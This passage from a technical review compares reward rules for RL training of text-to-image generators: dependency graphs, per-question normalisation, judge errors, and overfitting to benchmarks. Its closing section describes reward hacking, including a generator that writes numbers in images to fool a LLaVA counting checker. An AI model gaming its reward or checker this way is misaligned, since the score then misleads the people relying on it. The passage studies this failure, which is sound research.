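In real prompts, a wrong answer can remove more of the reward. In the median training prompt that Ban and colleagues used, the question with the most direct dependents had five, and in one prompt it had 52. In a prompt with 17 questions, a wrong "no" to a question with five dependents removes six answers from the score, over a third of the reward. The two better judges in their accuracy test wrongly rejected about 4 per cent of the requirements that images met. At that rate, about one image in every group of 24 would lose that much. The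 error rate is probably lower for a large object in the middle of the picture and higher for one that is small or partly hidden.

When Gemini-3-flash judged the portrait of Vishnu in a single call, 13 of the 33 questions counted as "no" because a prerequisite had failed. Eight of these asked what the hands hold or show, and the scoring program skipped them because the questions about four arms from each shoulder had failed. Skipping them made little difference, because the judge said "yes" to only one of the eight when it answered each question separately. A generator that gets the arms wrong usually gets the hands wrong too. Missing the peepal tree did more harm, because the program then skipped the questions about its leaves and the sunlight, and the judge had said "yes" to both when it answered them separately.

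A more lenient rule would leave the dependent questions out of the total instead of counting them as failures. Image B would then have five "yes" answers out of six, or 0.83, and a judge that overlooked D's teapot would lower D's score by less. But an image showing only two red mugs, with neither teapot nor sign, would score 0.6 on five questions, compared with 0.375 under the dependency rule, so the penalty for leaving things out of the picture would again be small.

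### Flat lists against question graphs

Ban and colleagues tested the dependency rule by training SD3.5-M twice, for 1,000 steps each time, once with the dependencies and once with the questions treated as a flat list. Both runs used the same questions, the same judge and PickScore as a second reward. Gemini-3-flash then compared the two models' images for 1,000 new prompts and chose the version with dependencies in 54.2 per cent of comparisons.

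This is the most direct evidence for the rule, and it favours the graph by a modest margin. The source of the advantage is less clear, because the rule changes only the faithfulness reward, yet when Ban and colleagues separated the comparisons by topic, the version with dependencies won 54.2 per cent on visual quality and only 52.5 per cent on faithfulness. They inferred the faithfulness result by searching the judge's written reasons for keywords, which left 30 to 40 per cent of the judgements unclassified. The comparison also uses only one trained model of each kind, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of the gap.

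Even without a graph, the flat version could give zero to a question about the colour of an absent teapot, because the judge could answer "irrelevant" as well as "yes" or "no", and the program counted "irrelevant" as a failure. The dependency rule matters only when the judge answers "yes" about something absent, as it did for image B, so a judge that made this mistake more often might have produced a larger difference.

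Ban and colleagues cite a second comparison in support of the rule. A combined list of faithfulness and visual-quality questions, scored with dependencies, beat a flat list in the style of RubricRL by 54 per cent to 46. But the combined list had about 29 questions per prompt and the flat one 15.5, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the dependencies. On faithfulness alone, the flat list beat Ban and colleagues' main method by 54.8 to 45.2, though their method also trained on PickScore, which may have made it less faithful. A generator can still learn a good deal from a list without a dependency graph.

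### Ties and groups without a signal

All-or-nothing scoring matches what a demanding user wants, but it gives the generator very little to learn from when prompts are long. Suppose a prompt has 30 requirements and an image meets each independently with a probability of 0.9. About 4 per cent of images are perfect, and 35 per cent of groups of 24 contain no perfect image. If the probability falls to 0.8, that share rises to 97 per cent. The generator learns nothing from a group with no perfect image because every image gets the same score, even if one meets 29 requirements and another meets 15.

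Judge errors make this worse. If the judge wrongly rejects 4 per cent of the requirements that an image meets, a perfect image passes all 30 questions only 29 per cent of the time. If the judge also wrongly accepts one unmet requirement in six, an image with one real mistake would pass about 5 per cent of the time. Passes would still be informative, but rare. The penalty that Li and colleagues used for coloured shapes is a compromise, because it keeps partial credit but cuts it to a quarter when a relation fails.

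The plain mean produces fewer empty groups, but pass-or-fail answers still lead to ties because ten criteria allow only 11 different rewards. In the mug example, if the judge made a single error and misread the correct sign in image D, all four images would score 0.875 under the plain mean, and the generator would learn nothing from the group. Under the dependency rule, image B would still score lower than the others, so the generator would at least learn to draw the teapot.

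Graded answers break these ties, but dividing by a small standard deviation then magnifies the judge's noise. The noise is magnified less when real differences between images spread the rewards further apart. The group's standard deviation is 0.136 under the dependency rule and 0.054 under the plain mean. A random error of 0.02 in one image's reward therefore shifts its advantage by about 0.15 under the dependency rule and 0.37 under the plain mean, ignoring the error's small effect on the group's mean and standard deviation.

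Another approach is to choose more informative groups. Feng and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on an autoregressive generator built on Phi3, which produces an image as a sequence of tokens instead of denoising it. Ordinary sampling, with four images per prompt, gave a GenEval score of 0.835. DAPO, a method from language-model training that discards prompts whose samples are all right or all wrong, gave 0.833. With ten criteria per prompt, an image rarely meets all or none of them, so DAPO probably had little to discard.

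Their own method generates 16 images and trains on four, some chosen for their high rewards and the rest at random. This raised the score to 0.847. When they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the rewards from all 16 images instead of the four they kept, the score was 0.834. Keeping the best images raises the group's mean, so an image needs a higher reward to earn a positive advantage. But these differences are about as large as GenEval's usual variation between random seeds, and generating 16 images requires four times as much sampling as generating only the four used for training.

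### One difficult requirement among thirty

Under the plain mean, each of 30 requirements is worth 0.033. Suppose 29 of them are fairly easy, and each image meets each one with a probability of 0.8. Random variation on these 29 alone gives the reward a standard deviation of about 0.072. Meeting the one difficult requirement then raises an image's advantage by less than half a standard deviation, and an image that meets it scores lower than one that fails it but meets two more of the easy ones. Over many groups, the updates still push the generator toward meeting the difficult requirement, but only weakly. If no image in a group meets that requirement, it contributes nothing to the update.

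Ban and colleagues tried a rule that counters this. They normalised each question separately within the group and then added the results:

$$A_i=\sum_{q=1}^{N}\frac{y_{q,i}-\text{mean}(y_q)}{\text{std}(y_q)},$$

where $y_{q,i}$ is the answer for image $i$, and the mean and standard deviation cover all images in the group. If one image out of 24 meets a requirement, it gains 4.8 from that question and each of the others loses 0.21. If half the images meet it, each gains or loses only 1. Rare successes therefore count for much more than common ones.

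With the dependency rule applied first, the results for the four mug images are 0.73 for A, −3.89 for B, 0.42 for C and 2.73 for D. A and C no longer tie, because B also fails on the teapot's colour, as A does, while only C gets the sign wrong. The penalty for a mistake depends on how many other images in the group make it.

This rule has two drawbacks. A single mistaken "yes" among 24 answers gets the same 4.8 as a real success, so the rule amplifies the judge's rarest errors most. The sum also tends to grow with the number of questions, so prompts with long lists influence the generator more. Dividing by the number of questions would remove this effect, but Ban and colleagues used the sum.

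One experiment on SD3.5-M compared three ways of combining the answers with a second reward, PickScore. The first added the raw share of "yes" answers to PickScore before normalising. The second normalised the two rewards separately, and the third normalised each question separately. Gemini-3-flash chose between the resulting images for 1,000 prompts.

| Comparison | Overall preference | Faithfulness only |
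|---|---|---|
| Share normalised separately against raw sum | 51.3 to 48.7 | 42.8 to 57.2 |
| Share normalised separately against every question normalised | 52.8 to 47.2 | 42.8 to 57.2 |
| Raw sum against every question normalised | 53.9 to 46.1 | 52.6 to 47.4 |

Normalising the share of "yes" answers as a single reward ranked first overall but last on faithfulness. Normalising each question separately ranked last overall, and its faithfulness was better than the single share's but worse than the raw sum's. The experiment therefore does not clearly support normalising questions separately. It also does not test that idea in isolation, because each version changes how much the questions count relative to PickScore. A sum of many normalised questions outweighs PickScore more than a single normalised share does, and that alone could explain its better faithfulness. The faithfulness figures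 again come from keyword searches, and the overall lead of 51.3 to 48.7 is within sampling error.

### Multiplying instead of adding

Multiplying the yes-probabilities together is a softer version of all-or-nothing scoring, but the product tends to shrink as the list of questions grows. Taking the geometric mean corrects for this. If the judge gives seven of the eight mug questions 0.95 and the eighth 0.05, the plain mean is 0.84 and the geometric mean is 0.66. One clear failure lowers the geometric mean far more than the plain mean, and good scores on the other questions cannot fully make up for it.

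The geometric mean depends heavily on how close to zero the judge scores a failed question. If the failed question scores 0.001 instead of 0.05, the plain mean barely changes, but the geometric mean falls to 0.40. Both scores mean "no", and the difference between them may only reflect the judge's poor calibration.

Huang and colleagues use multiplication in a safer place. They average the yes-probabilities of the content questions, average those of the quality questions separately, and take the geometric mean of the two averages:

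$$r=\sqrt{\bar v_{\text{sem}}\;\bar v_{\text{qua}}}.$$

One extreme answer now affects only its share of one average. The formula also counts content and quality equally, however many questions each has. The prompt about the blue ship in the sky has three content questions and five quality questions, so a plain mean over all eight would give quality five eighths of the weight.

Multiplication also gives more reward for improving the lower score. If content scores 0.9 and quality 0.4, the reward is 0.60. Raising quality by 0.1 adds 0.07 to the reward, while raising content by 0.1 adds only 0.03. Within each list, the score is still a plain mean, so a missing ship lowers it no more than a missing cloud if each has one question.

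### Learning the weights from human choices

Equal weights are a default rather than a finding, and people may care more about a missing teapot than about a misspelt sign. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) learns weights from pairs of images between which people have chosen. A VLM scores the images on a pool of written criteria, and a logistic regression finds the weights that best predict the choices. In the usual form of such a regression, the probability that people prefer the first image is

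$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_j w_j d_j}},$$

where $d_j$ is the first image's lead on criterion $j$ and $w_j$ is that criterion's weight. The fitting procedure also charges a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, known as an $\ell_1$ penalty. This drives the weights of unhelpful criteria to exactly zero, which leaves a short list. The method then looks for pairs that are hard to predict and uses them to add criteria to the pool, without retraining the VLM.

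*AutoRubric-T2I* reports that VLM judges given only written instructions can be up to 10 per cent worse than trained preference models at predicting human choices on standard datasets. Learned weights could narrow that gap while keeping the criteria readable.

The approach has limits for measuring faithfulness. A regression can learn a weight only for a criterion that recurs across many pairs, such as "the number of objects is correct". A question like "Is the teapot blue?" is specific to one prompt, so it would have to use the weight learned for its question type. The regression is also fitted to human preferences, so it may give little weight to small requirements that seldom affect people's votes.

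### Choosing prompts by difficulty

Choosing different prompts can also improve the training signal, without changing the rule for combining answers. If every image for a prompt fails in the same way, no such rule will help, but a simpler prompt may produce both successes and failures. This is why a curriculum moves from easy prompts to hard ones. Wang and colleagues do this in CompGen by changing the target difficulty of the scene graphs during training.

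They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, which starts at 42 per cent on GenEval, with three schedules. Random sampling from all difficulty levels peaked at 52.1 per cent. A strict progression from easy to hard reached 53.8 per cent, and a gradual one, in which the most likely difficulty shifts over time along a bell-shaped curve, reached 54.6 per cent after 500 steps. Most of the improvement came from the training itself, not the order of difficulty. The gradual schedule beat random sampling by only 2.5 percentage points, not much more than the variation between random seeds, and scores under all three schedules eventually fell with further training.

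Wang and colleagues also describe a curriculum-weighted reward, which multiplies each answer's score by the schedule's probabilities. In the formula as printed, the multiplier is the same for every question and image at a given step. A common factor cancels when the program computes the group-relative advantage, so this weighting would not change the update, and the curriculum would affect training only through the choice of prompts.

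The definition of difficulty made a larger difference than the schedule. Training on 10,000 prompts spread evenly over levels 1 to 10 gave an average of 66.6 per cent across five benchmarks with CompGen's formula, and 62.1 per cent when difficulty was the total number of objects, attributes and relations. Wang and colleagues say their formula did better because it captures how quickly complexity grows as elements combine. But the generator may simply have benefited from longer prompts, rather than from a better measure of difficulty. A scene with five objects, ten attributes and five relations has a difficulty of 10 under CompGen's formula but 20 under the simple sum, so the formula allows much longer prompts within the same ten levels. Wang and colleagues also found that training on mostly easy or mostly hard prompts generalised poorly, and that a balanced range worked better.

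## Do question-based rewards beat a single overall score?

Two earlier projects had already used visual questions to train generators. *DreamSync* (2023) had a generator draw several images for each prompt, used question answering to pick out the faithful ones, and fine-tuned the generator only on those. *Selftok* (2025), an autoregressive generator that builds an image from discrete tokens, used reinforcement learning instead, and its reward was the average of the answers to questions derived from tuples, much like those of Davidsonian Scene Graph.

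Image generators usually score higher on tests of faithfulness to the prompt after training on question-based rewards. This doesn't show that the questions helped, because a cruder reward might have produced a similar improvement. Even when a question-based reward beats a single overall score in a direct comparison, the advantage has three possible explanations. Splitting the prompt may produce a better training signal, the model answering the questions may be more capable than the one giving the overall score, or the training prompts and questions may resemble the test. In most of the experiments below, at least two of these could explain the result.

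### Ten criteria against six other rewards

Feng and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They trained each of four generators separately with seven rewards, keeping the training method and settings the same for each generator. The prompts were captions that o4-mini had written for 11,000 images. One reward was the share of ten pass-or-fail criteria that an image met, with o4-mini as the judge. The other six were CLIPScore (CLIP's similarity between image and prompt), three trained reward models (HPSv2, UnifiedReward and LLaVA-Reward-Phi), and two fixed mixtures of several automatic measures (AR-GRPO and X-Omni). The table shows GenEval scores.

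| Generator | Before training | Best rival reward | Ten criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3, 3.8 billion parameters (autoregressive) | 0.762 | 0.809 (CLIPScore) | 0.847 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters (autoregressive) | 0.524 | 0.573 (UnifiedReward) | 0.601 |
| Qwen-Image (flow) | 0.841 | 0.854 (X-Omni) | 0.909 |
| FLUX.1 dev (flow) | 0.812 | 0.852 (CLIPScore) | 0.897 |

The criteria-based reward produced the highest GenEval scores on all four generators. It led by 0.03 to 0.06, more than the 0.01 to 0.02 by which scores typically vary with the random seed. Much of the lead came from requirements that overall scores tend to miss. Phi3's counting score rose from 0.46 to 0.61, while no rival reward raised it above 0.54. On prompts with two coloured objects, Qwen-Image's score rose from 0.68 to 0.83, while no rival raised it above 0.73. The preference model HPSv2 lowered Qwen-Image's overall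 score from 0.841 to 0.794. In a separate study with 100 prompts, people compared images from generators trained on the different rewards and most often chose those from the criteria-trained generator.

CLIPScore did surprisingly well as a reward, given that it is poor at matching colours to objects. Training with it produced more than half of the improvement that Phi3 made with the ten criteria, and nearly half of FLUX's. Much of the gain in such experiments therefore seems to come from reinforcement learning with almost any sensible reward.

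The lead was smaller on DPG-Bench, a test with long, descriptive prompts. The criteria again came first on all four generators, but on Qwen-Image they nearly tied with UnifiedReward, 86.2 to 86.0. FLUX rose from 64.0 to 67.7, but 64.0 is suspiciously low, since Huang and colleagues list the same model at 83.8. Something in the set-up probably lowered FLUX's scores, so its gain on this test is hard to interpret.

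The smallest generator's counting score stayed at 0.25 after training. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the judge, o4-mini, which miscounts objects in poor images, such as overlapping zebras or tangled bicycles. Another of their results casts doubt on this explanation. They took the same generator as it was before training, had it make eight images per prompt, and kept the four that o4-mini scored highest. This raised the counting score to 0.375, so o4-mini's scores were accurate enough to pick out images with better counts. The generator may simply have been too small to learn counting from this amount of training, or easier criteria may have dominated its reward.

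### How much of the lead belongs to the judge?

Feng and colleagues also trained Phi3 with less capable judges checking the criteria. With Qwen2.5-VL models of 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters as judges, Phi3 scored 0.791, 0.796 and 0.812 on GenEval, compared with 0.847 with o4-mini. Training with CLIPScore, which uses no questions, gave 0.809. The criteria therefore did worse than CLIPScore with the two smaller judges and only negligibly better with the largest. None of the six rival rewards used o4-mini, so the main comparison doesn't separate the effect of the criteria from the effect of a better judge.

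Even with a good judge, the number of criteria mattered. When o4-mini checked only four criteria per prompt, Phi3 scored 0.787, and its counting score was 0.46, the same as before training. Phi3 scored 0.833 with eight criteria, 0.847 with ten, and 0.843 with twelve. Four criteria leave many requirements unchecked, so these results show that the reward has to cover the whole prompt. An overall score might also do that, so the results don't show that separate answers are necessary.

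Pass-or-fail answers also worked better than finer scores for each criterion, by 0.847 to 0.817. Huang and colleagues found the opposite with Bagel, where graded answers had a small advantage. Their grades were the probability of a "yes" answer. If o4-mini instead wrote out its grades as numbers, they may have been less reliable.

Some of the 0.847 is probably luck. It came from training on four images chosen out of 16, while ordinary sampling of four gave 0.835. Choosing four from 8, 16, 32 and 64 images gave 0.829, 0.847, 0.833 and 0.834. If choosing from more images helped, the pools of 32 and 64 should have done at least as well as the pool of 16. Instead, the pool size used for the main result scored higher than both the smaller and larger ones, which is what chance variation between runs would produce. A safer estimate for the criteria is about 0.835, which still beats CLIPScore by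 0.026.

### One judge, asked in different ways

A fairer test uses the same judge for both kinds of reward. Huang and colleagues trained SD3.5-M and Bagel on each kind, with Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B as the judge. One reward was the judge's overall rating from 0 to 10, based on a published method called VIEScore. The other came from its graded answers to separate questions. The table also includes the two Bagel runs described earlier, one with hard answers and one with merged questions.

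| Generator | Reward | TIIF-Bench, short prompts | TIIF-Bench, long prompts | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | None | 74.0 | 73.2 | 79.8 |
| SD3.5-M | PickScore | 77.6 | 76.3 | 80.4 |
| SD3.5-M | Overall rating | 76.2 | 72.9 | 82.9 |
| SD3.5-M | Separate questions, graded | 79.1 | 77.7 | 86.0 |
| Bagel | None | 75.2 | 78.6 | 84.0 |
| Bagel | Overall rating | 79.1 | 77.9 | 81.7 |
| Bagel | Merged questions, graded | 78.2 | 79.7 | 81.1 |
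| Bagel | Separate questions, hard answers | 79.0 | 78.9 | 84.0 |
| Bagel | Separate questions, graded | 78.9 | 79.5 | 85.1 |

On GenEval, separate questions beat the overall rating by about three points on both generators. Both rewards used the same judge, so a more capable judge can't explain the gap. But the rewards also differ in how they are computed, since the overall rating is a number the judge writes out and the question-based reward is an average of the judge's probabilities.

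The runs with hard answers and merged questions help separate these effects. When both rewards used hard answers instead of probabilities, separate questions still scored 2.3 points higher than the overall rating on GenEval. Merging the questions while keeping the probabilities lowered the GenEval score to 81.1, slightly below that of the overall rating. Both results suggest that splitting the prompt itself helps, at least for the counts and positions that GenEval tests. Bagel's results on TIIF-Bench support this much more weakly. All its trained versions scored between 78.2 and 79.1 on short prompts, and the merged questions did best on long ones. Each row comes from a single training run, so differences of about one point could easily be due to chance.

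The improvement over the original Bagel was modest. Huang and colleagues' main result is for a version trained to revise its own images. When this version generated images at 512 pixels, the training resolution, without revising them, it scored 84.2 on GenEval and 86.3 on DPG-Bench, compared with 84.0 and 85.0 for the original. At 1,024 pixels, its GenEval score was lower than the original's, at 86.1 compared with 86.6, and both scored 85.1 on DPG-Bench. A version trained for ordinary generation scored higher at 1,024 pixels, with 87.4 on GenEval and 85.9 on DPG-Bench.

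Three annotators also compared images for 200 prompts from real users. They judged that the trained model followed the prompt better in 36.5 per cent of comparisons and the original Bagel in 25.5 per cent, and called the rest ties. The trained model led by 10 percentage points in overall preference, and by 17 according to the reward used for training. This study compared the trained model only with the original, so it supports training on questions but can't show that an overall rating would have done worse.

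It is also unclear which questions produced the gains. At 1,024 pixels, training on the content questions alone left Bagel's score on the short TIIF-Bench prompts almost unchanged (76.4 before and 76.3 after) and raised its score on the long ones from 76.2 to 77.7. Adding questions about anatomy, lighting and other aspects of quality raised the scores to 78.7 and 79.5. The quality questions thus added more than the content questions did, which is odd for a test of instruction following. This is possibly because the test's judge recognises well-drawn objects more easily.

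### Partial credit against true or false

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-C1*, compared separate questions with the crudest overall score, a single verdict on whether the image matches the prompt. Their judge, based on Qwen3-VL-8B, splits the prompt into questions, decides each one, and reports the share that the image meets. They trained it in two steps. It first learned to decompose prompts by imitating a larger model. A second stage used reinforcement learning, and each image whose prompt had $K$ questions provided $K+1$ exercises. In $K$ of them, the judge earned a reward for answering one question correctly. In the remaining exercise, it gave an overall score $\hat S$ and earned

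$$1-|\hat S - S^*|,$$

where $S^*$ is the correct score. The rival judge started from the same base model but learned to answer only "true" or "false" for the whole prompt.

*OmniVerifier-C1* includes a short proof that partial credit ranks images better. Let $q_k$ be the probability that an image meets exactly $k$ of the $K$ requirements, and take two images that meet different numbers of them. A true-or-false reward can rank the pair only if one of the images meets every requirement. The probability that it gives the better image the higher reward is therefore

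$$\frac{2q_K(1-q_K)}{1-\sum_{k=0}^{K} q_k^2}.$$

Suppose a prompt has three requirements, and images meet none, one, two or all of them with probabilities 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. By the formula, an all-or-nothing score correctly ranks $0.32/0.70$, or 46 per cent, of the image pairs that differ in the number of requirements met, and ties the rest. The share of requirements met ranks all of these pairs correctly. The proof assumes a perfect decomposition and a judge that makes no mistakes. It does not cover overall scores that can take intermediate values, so it supports partial credit rather than separate questions.

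The training results also favor the question-based judge. SD3.5-M started at 0.66 on GenEval and, after 200 updates, reached 0.68 with the true-or-false judge, 0.73 with UnifiedReward, and 0.77 with the question-based judge. FLUX.1 dev started at 0.68 and reached 0.70, 0.74, and 0.79, respectively. The two specially trained judges scored 0.684 and 0.672 on ViVerBench, a test of how well models check images, so a difference in their accuracy probably explains little of the gap in training results.

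UnifiedReward is a stronger baseline because it gives intermediate scores. But Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* that it can only give whole-number ratings when it scores one image at a time. Several images in a group can therefore receive the same rating. Question-based rewards may outperform it as much because its ratings are coarse as because it doesn't split the prompt.

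Before training, the generator SD3.5-M scores 0.66 in *OmniVerifier-C1* but 79.8 per cent in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Different sampling settings or prompt wording may explain the gap. Feng and colleagues, for example, had GenEval's prompts rewritten for their autoregressive models. Only gains within one paper are therefore comparable, and even these depend on how much room the generator had to improve.

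### Scoring the whole prompt without a rating

So far, the overall scores have been verdicts, written ratings, or scores from models that are often much weaker than a current VLM. A whole-prompt reward can avoid all three weaknesses. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PromptEcho*, show the image to a frozen Qwen3-VL-32B with the instruction "Describe this image in detail." Instead of letting the model write a description, they supply the original prompt as the description and measure how probable the model finds it. The reward is the average log-probability of the prompt's tokens,

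$$R(x,c)=\frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{t=1}^{|c|}\log p\big(c_t\mid c_{<t},\,x,\,q\big),$$

where $x$ is the image, $c$ the prompt, $|c|$ its length in tokens, $c_t$ its token number $t$, $c_{<t}$ the tokens before it, and $q$ the instruction.

For the prompt "two red mugs to the left of a blue book", the model might give "red" a probability of 0.5 when the image shows red mugs and 0.02 when it shows blue ones. Words such as "of" are about equally probable either way, so they make little difference when the training program compares images from the same prompt. The method needs one pass through the model per image and no decomposer, so it can't lose a requirement by leaving it out of a question list. It also subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, which avoids inflating tiny differences.

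It can still undervalue small requirements. In the example, the wrong colour lowers the sum of log-probabilities by 3.2. This lowers the average by 0.32 for a ten-token prompt but by only 0.01 for a 300-token prompt, where small variations in the other tokens could easily hide it. A long question list also gives each requirement less weight, but it contains only requirements, whereas this score counts every word of the prompt. If a long prompt mentions the red mugs twice, the model can also predict the second "red" from the first, whatever the image shows.

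The reward worked well in practice. The training prompts were detailed captions, usually 200 to 400 words long, that Qwen3-VL-32B wrote for about 100,000 images. Training raised the GenEval score of Z-Image, a recent open generator, from 0.75 to 0.82, and that of QwenImage-2512 from 0.74 to 0.79. Z-Image improved in the areas where questions are supposed to have an advantage: from 0.75 to 0.85 in counting, from 0.41 to 0.52 in position, and from 0.59 to 0.73 for two coloured objects. Its TIIF-Bench scores rose from 84.9 to 88.5 on short prompts and from 83.2 to 88.9 on long ones.

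*PromptEcho* compares two ways of scoring an image against the whole prompt without questions, using the same judge, Qwen3-VL-32B. Training Z-Image worked well when the judge's probabilities provided the score. When the judge wrote out an overall rating instead, Z-Image reached only 0.76 on GenEval, and its score on short TIIF-Bench prompts fell to 82.4. The judge often gave every image in a group the same rating, which left Z-Image nothing to learn from. Some of the advantage that Huang and colleagues found for questions over an overall rating may therefore come from the weakness of written ratings. Their result with merged questions is harder to explain this way, because those answers were also probabilities.

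The strength of the judge matters here too. With an 8-billion-parameter judge from the same family, Z-Image's GenEval score rose to only 0.77, but its TIIF-Bench scores were about as good as with the larger judge, slightly higher on short prompts and slightly lower on long ones.

### Training a better overall judge

Su and colleagues argue that overall scores do poorly because the models that produce them don't recognise what is in an image accurately enough. They tested whether reward models could pick the correct one of two descriptions of the same image, which might differ in an object, a colour, a position or a count. Guessing would be right half the time. PickScore averaged 63.8 per cent across eight tests and HPSv2 66.3. HPSv3, a newer preference model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 76.5, but the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 89.4 when asked whether each description fitted the image.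 Training on human preferences had therefore made the model worse at matching descriptions to images, which a faithfulness reward depends on.

This is another reason to be cautious about experiments that compare question-based rewards with preference models. A general VLM with intact visual skills answers the questions, while the preference model either never had those skills or has lost some of them. The question-based reward can therefore outperform the preference model even if splitting the prompt adds nothing.

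The remedy that Su and colleagues propose is to change the training data. An ordinary preference example contains one prompt and two images, and the model can often predict the winner from its looks. They added examples with one image and two prompts, only one of which is correct. Suppose the reward is the sum of a part that depends only on the image and a part that depends on how well the image matches the prompt,

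$$r(x,c)=a(x)+m(x,c).$$

For a single image $x$, the difference in reward between a correct prompt $c_w$ and a wrong one $c_l$ is $m(x,c_w)-m(x,c_l)$, where $m$ scores how well the image matches the prompt. The image's attractiveness, $a(x)$, cancels, so the model can learn only from the match. Su and colleagues made these comparisons from existing datasets of image questions and captions, without new human labels. The comparisons formed about a quarter of the 157,000 training pairs.

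A 2-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on this mixture picked the correct description 85.3 per cent of the time, compared with 78.4 per cent for the same model trained on preferences alone. Both versions predicted human preferences equally well. When the mixture-trained model was used as the reward for training SD3.5-M and SANA, another open generator, their GenEval scores were on average 5.5 per cent higher than with the other overall scores as rewards. SD3.5-M reached 61.5 per cent after 50 updates, but this low figure partly reflects sampling with few steps and no classifier-free guidance. The training prompts came from real users rather than GenEval's templates, so the lead is less likely to come from training on prompts that resemble the test.

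The comparison included VQAScore, which uses a single question about the whole prompt. It scored 79.2 per cent on the tests of visual understanding, while the untrained 2-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 85.4 per cent with a similar question. VQAScore is therefore a weak version of the single-question method. The strongest version would use a large, current VLM to answer the question. That version did well in Ramos and colleagues' comparison with human ratings, but they did not use it for training.

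None of these whole-prompt rewards has beaten separate questions under equal conditions. *PromptEcho* compares its reward with a written rating, and Su and colleagues' main training comparison is with other overall scores. The gains from these rewards still weaken the case for decomposition, because they show that a generator can learn counts, colours and positions from a single score that isn't computed from a list of questions.

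### Training for the test

Any reward can look better when it resembles the test used to evaluate it. In the most extreme case, SD3.5-M reached 0.95 on GenEval after training on GenEval-style prompts with GenEval's own detector as the reward. Question-based rewards seldom match a test that closely, but some are designed in ways that suit particular tests.

RubricRL trains on ordinary captions, but its reward criteria resemble the tests. Feng and colleagues' instructions for selecting the ten criteria name "GenEval indicators" as the main goal and reserve six or seven places for requirements such as objects, attributes, positions, counts and written text. The other places go to visual-quality criteria that the instructions associate with DPG-Bench. All of these are sensible things to check for almost any prompt, but the six rival rewards had no comparable instructions, so part of RubricRL's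 lead on GenEval and DPG-Bench may come from choosing criteria with those tests in mind.

Huang and colleagues built their 19,500 training prompts from 39 kinds of task, following the categories of TIIF-Bench. Gains on that benchmark are therefore weaker evidence of general improvement than gains on GenEval or in the human study. But the similarity can't explain why one of their rewards beat another, because they used the same training prompts for every reward.

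CompGen's prompts also resemble GenEval's, since both describe objects with attributes, counts and relations. Most of Stable Diffusion 1.5's gain of up to 12.6 points on GenEval could have come from training on similar prompts. Wang and colleagues used the same question-based reward in all three schedules, so their comparison doesn't show how an overall score would have done.

*OmniVerifier-C1* gives stronger evidence on this point because its gains of 0.11 on both generators came from training on prompts from ShareGPT-4o-Image, a general collection, without GenEval templates. The table shows what each comparison held equal. "Kind of score" means whether both rewards took the same form, such as probabilities, written ratings or verdicts.

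| Comparison | Same judge? | Same kind of score? | Shaped by the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues: ten criteria against six other rewards | No | No | Yes, through the criteria |
| Huang and colleagues: questions against an overall rating | Yes | No | Partly, through the prompts |
| Huang and colleagues: full lists against merged lists | Yes | Yes | Partly, through the prompts |
| *OmniVerifier-C1*: questions against true or false | Same base model, different training | No | No |

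Only the test with merged lists keeps both the judge and the kind of score the same. In that test, finer questions raise the GenEval score by about four points but make almost no difference on TIIF-Bench. The merged lists still contain up to ten questions, so the test doesn't compare decomposition with a single overall score.

The missing experiment would train the same generator in two separate runs, with the same prompts and the same VLM as the judge. One run would use the probability of "yes" to a single question about the whole prompt as the reward, and the other would use the average probability of "yes" across separate questions. A third run could use PromptEcho's reward. The result would matter in practice as well as in theory, because asking a single question takes much less compute than asking a full list.

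## How do image generators cheat these rewards?

Training can reinforce images that scored well for a reason nobody intended, so the reward rises while image quality stays the same or gets worse.

Black and colleagues give two early examples of this cheating. In one experiment, they rewarded images for being hard to compress. The generator's pictures eventually lost all recognisable content and became high-frequency noise, which JPEG compresses badly. In the other, the prompts asked for a specific number of animals, and LLaVA was the checker. The generator learned to write something like the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One image shows "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles.

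In the first case, the program measured every file size correctly, but the reward didn't require a recognisable picture. In the second, the checker was wrong about what the picture showed.

### Wrong answers and missing questions

A careful person can tell these two faults apart by answering the checker's question about the same image. If the person disagrees with the checker, the reward contains a wrong answer. If they agree but the image has still become worse, the reward is missing a question. The table gives an example of each fault for three kinds of checker, though the misread letter is hypothetical.

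| Checker | Wrong answer | Missing question |
|---|---|---|
| Object detector | Two overlapping cats share one box, so three cats pass as two | The giraffes are correct in number, but their surfaces are blurred |
| OCR system | A malformed letter passes as the correct one | The word "OPEN" is legible, but on a blank page instead of a neon sign |
| VLM judge | Lettering makes eight turtles pass as six | Every object is present, but the fine detail has gone |

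The two faults need different fixes. A more accurate checker would give fewer wrong answers, but it still wouldn't penalize blurred giraffes if the only question is how many there are.

The turtle images are a typographic attack, in which writing in a picture overrides what the picture shows. Researchers had already described this weakness in CLIP. Stable Diffusion 1.4, the generator in this experiment, was poor at counting, so rough lettering may have been an easier way to raise the score. The letters only had to be close enough to correct to affect LLaVA's description.

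Replacing that reward with a list of questions might not have helped, because the same lettering could also mislead LLaVA when it answers "Are there exactly six turtles?" An object detector would probably have resisted this trick, since it counts bounding boxes and ignores lettering. The evidence consists of example images, which show that the exploit can arise but not how often.

When Black and colleagues trained the generator on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", nearly all its images became more like cartoons or artwork. They suggest that pictures of animals doing human activities may mostly be cartoons in the generator's original training data, or that LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily than photographs. If the second explanation is right, LLaVA could describe every cartoon correctly and still push the generator towards cartoons, because it would more often fail to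 recognise a faithful photograph.

### One generator, three rewards

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) compared how different rewards affect the same generator. They used Janus-Pro, an autoregressive model, in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. In separate runs, they trained it on a preference reward (HPSv2), a detector reward (Grounding DINO, which finds objects from their written names) and an alignment reward (ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt). A fourth run combined HPSv2 with the detector. They tracked eight automatic scores over about 3,000 training steps.

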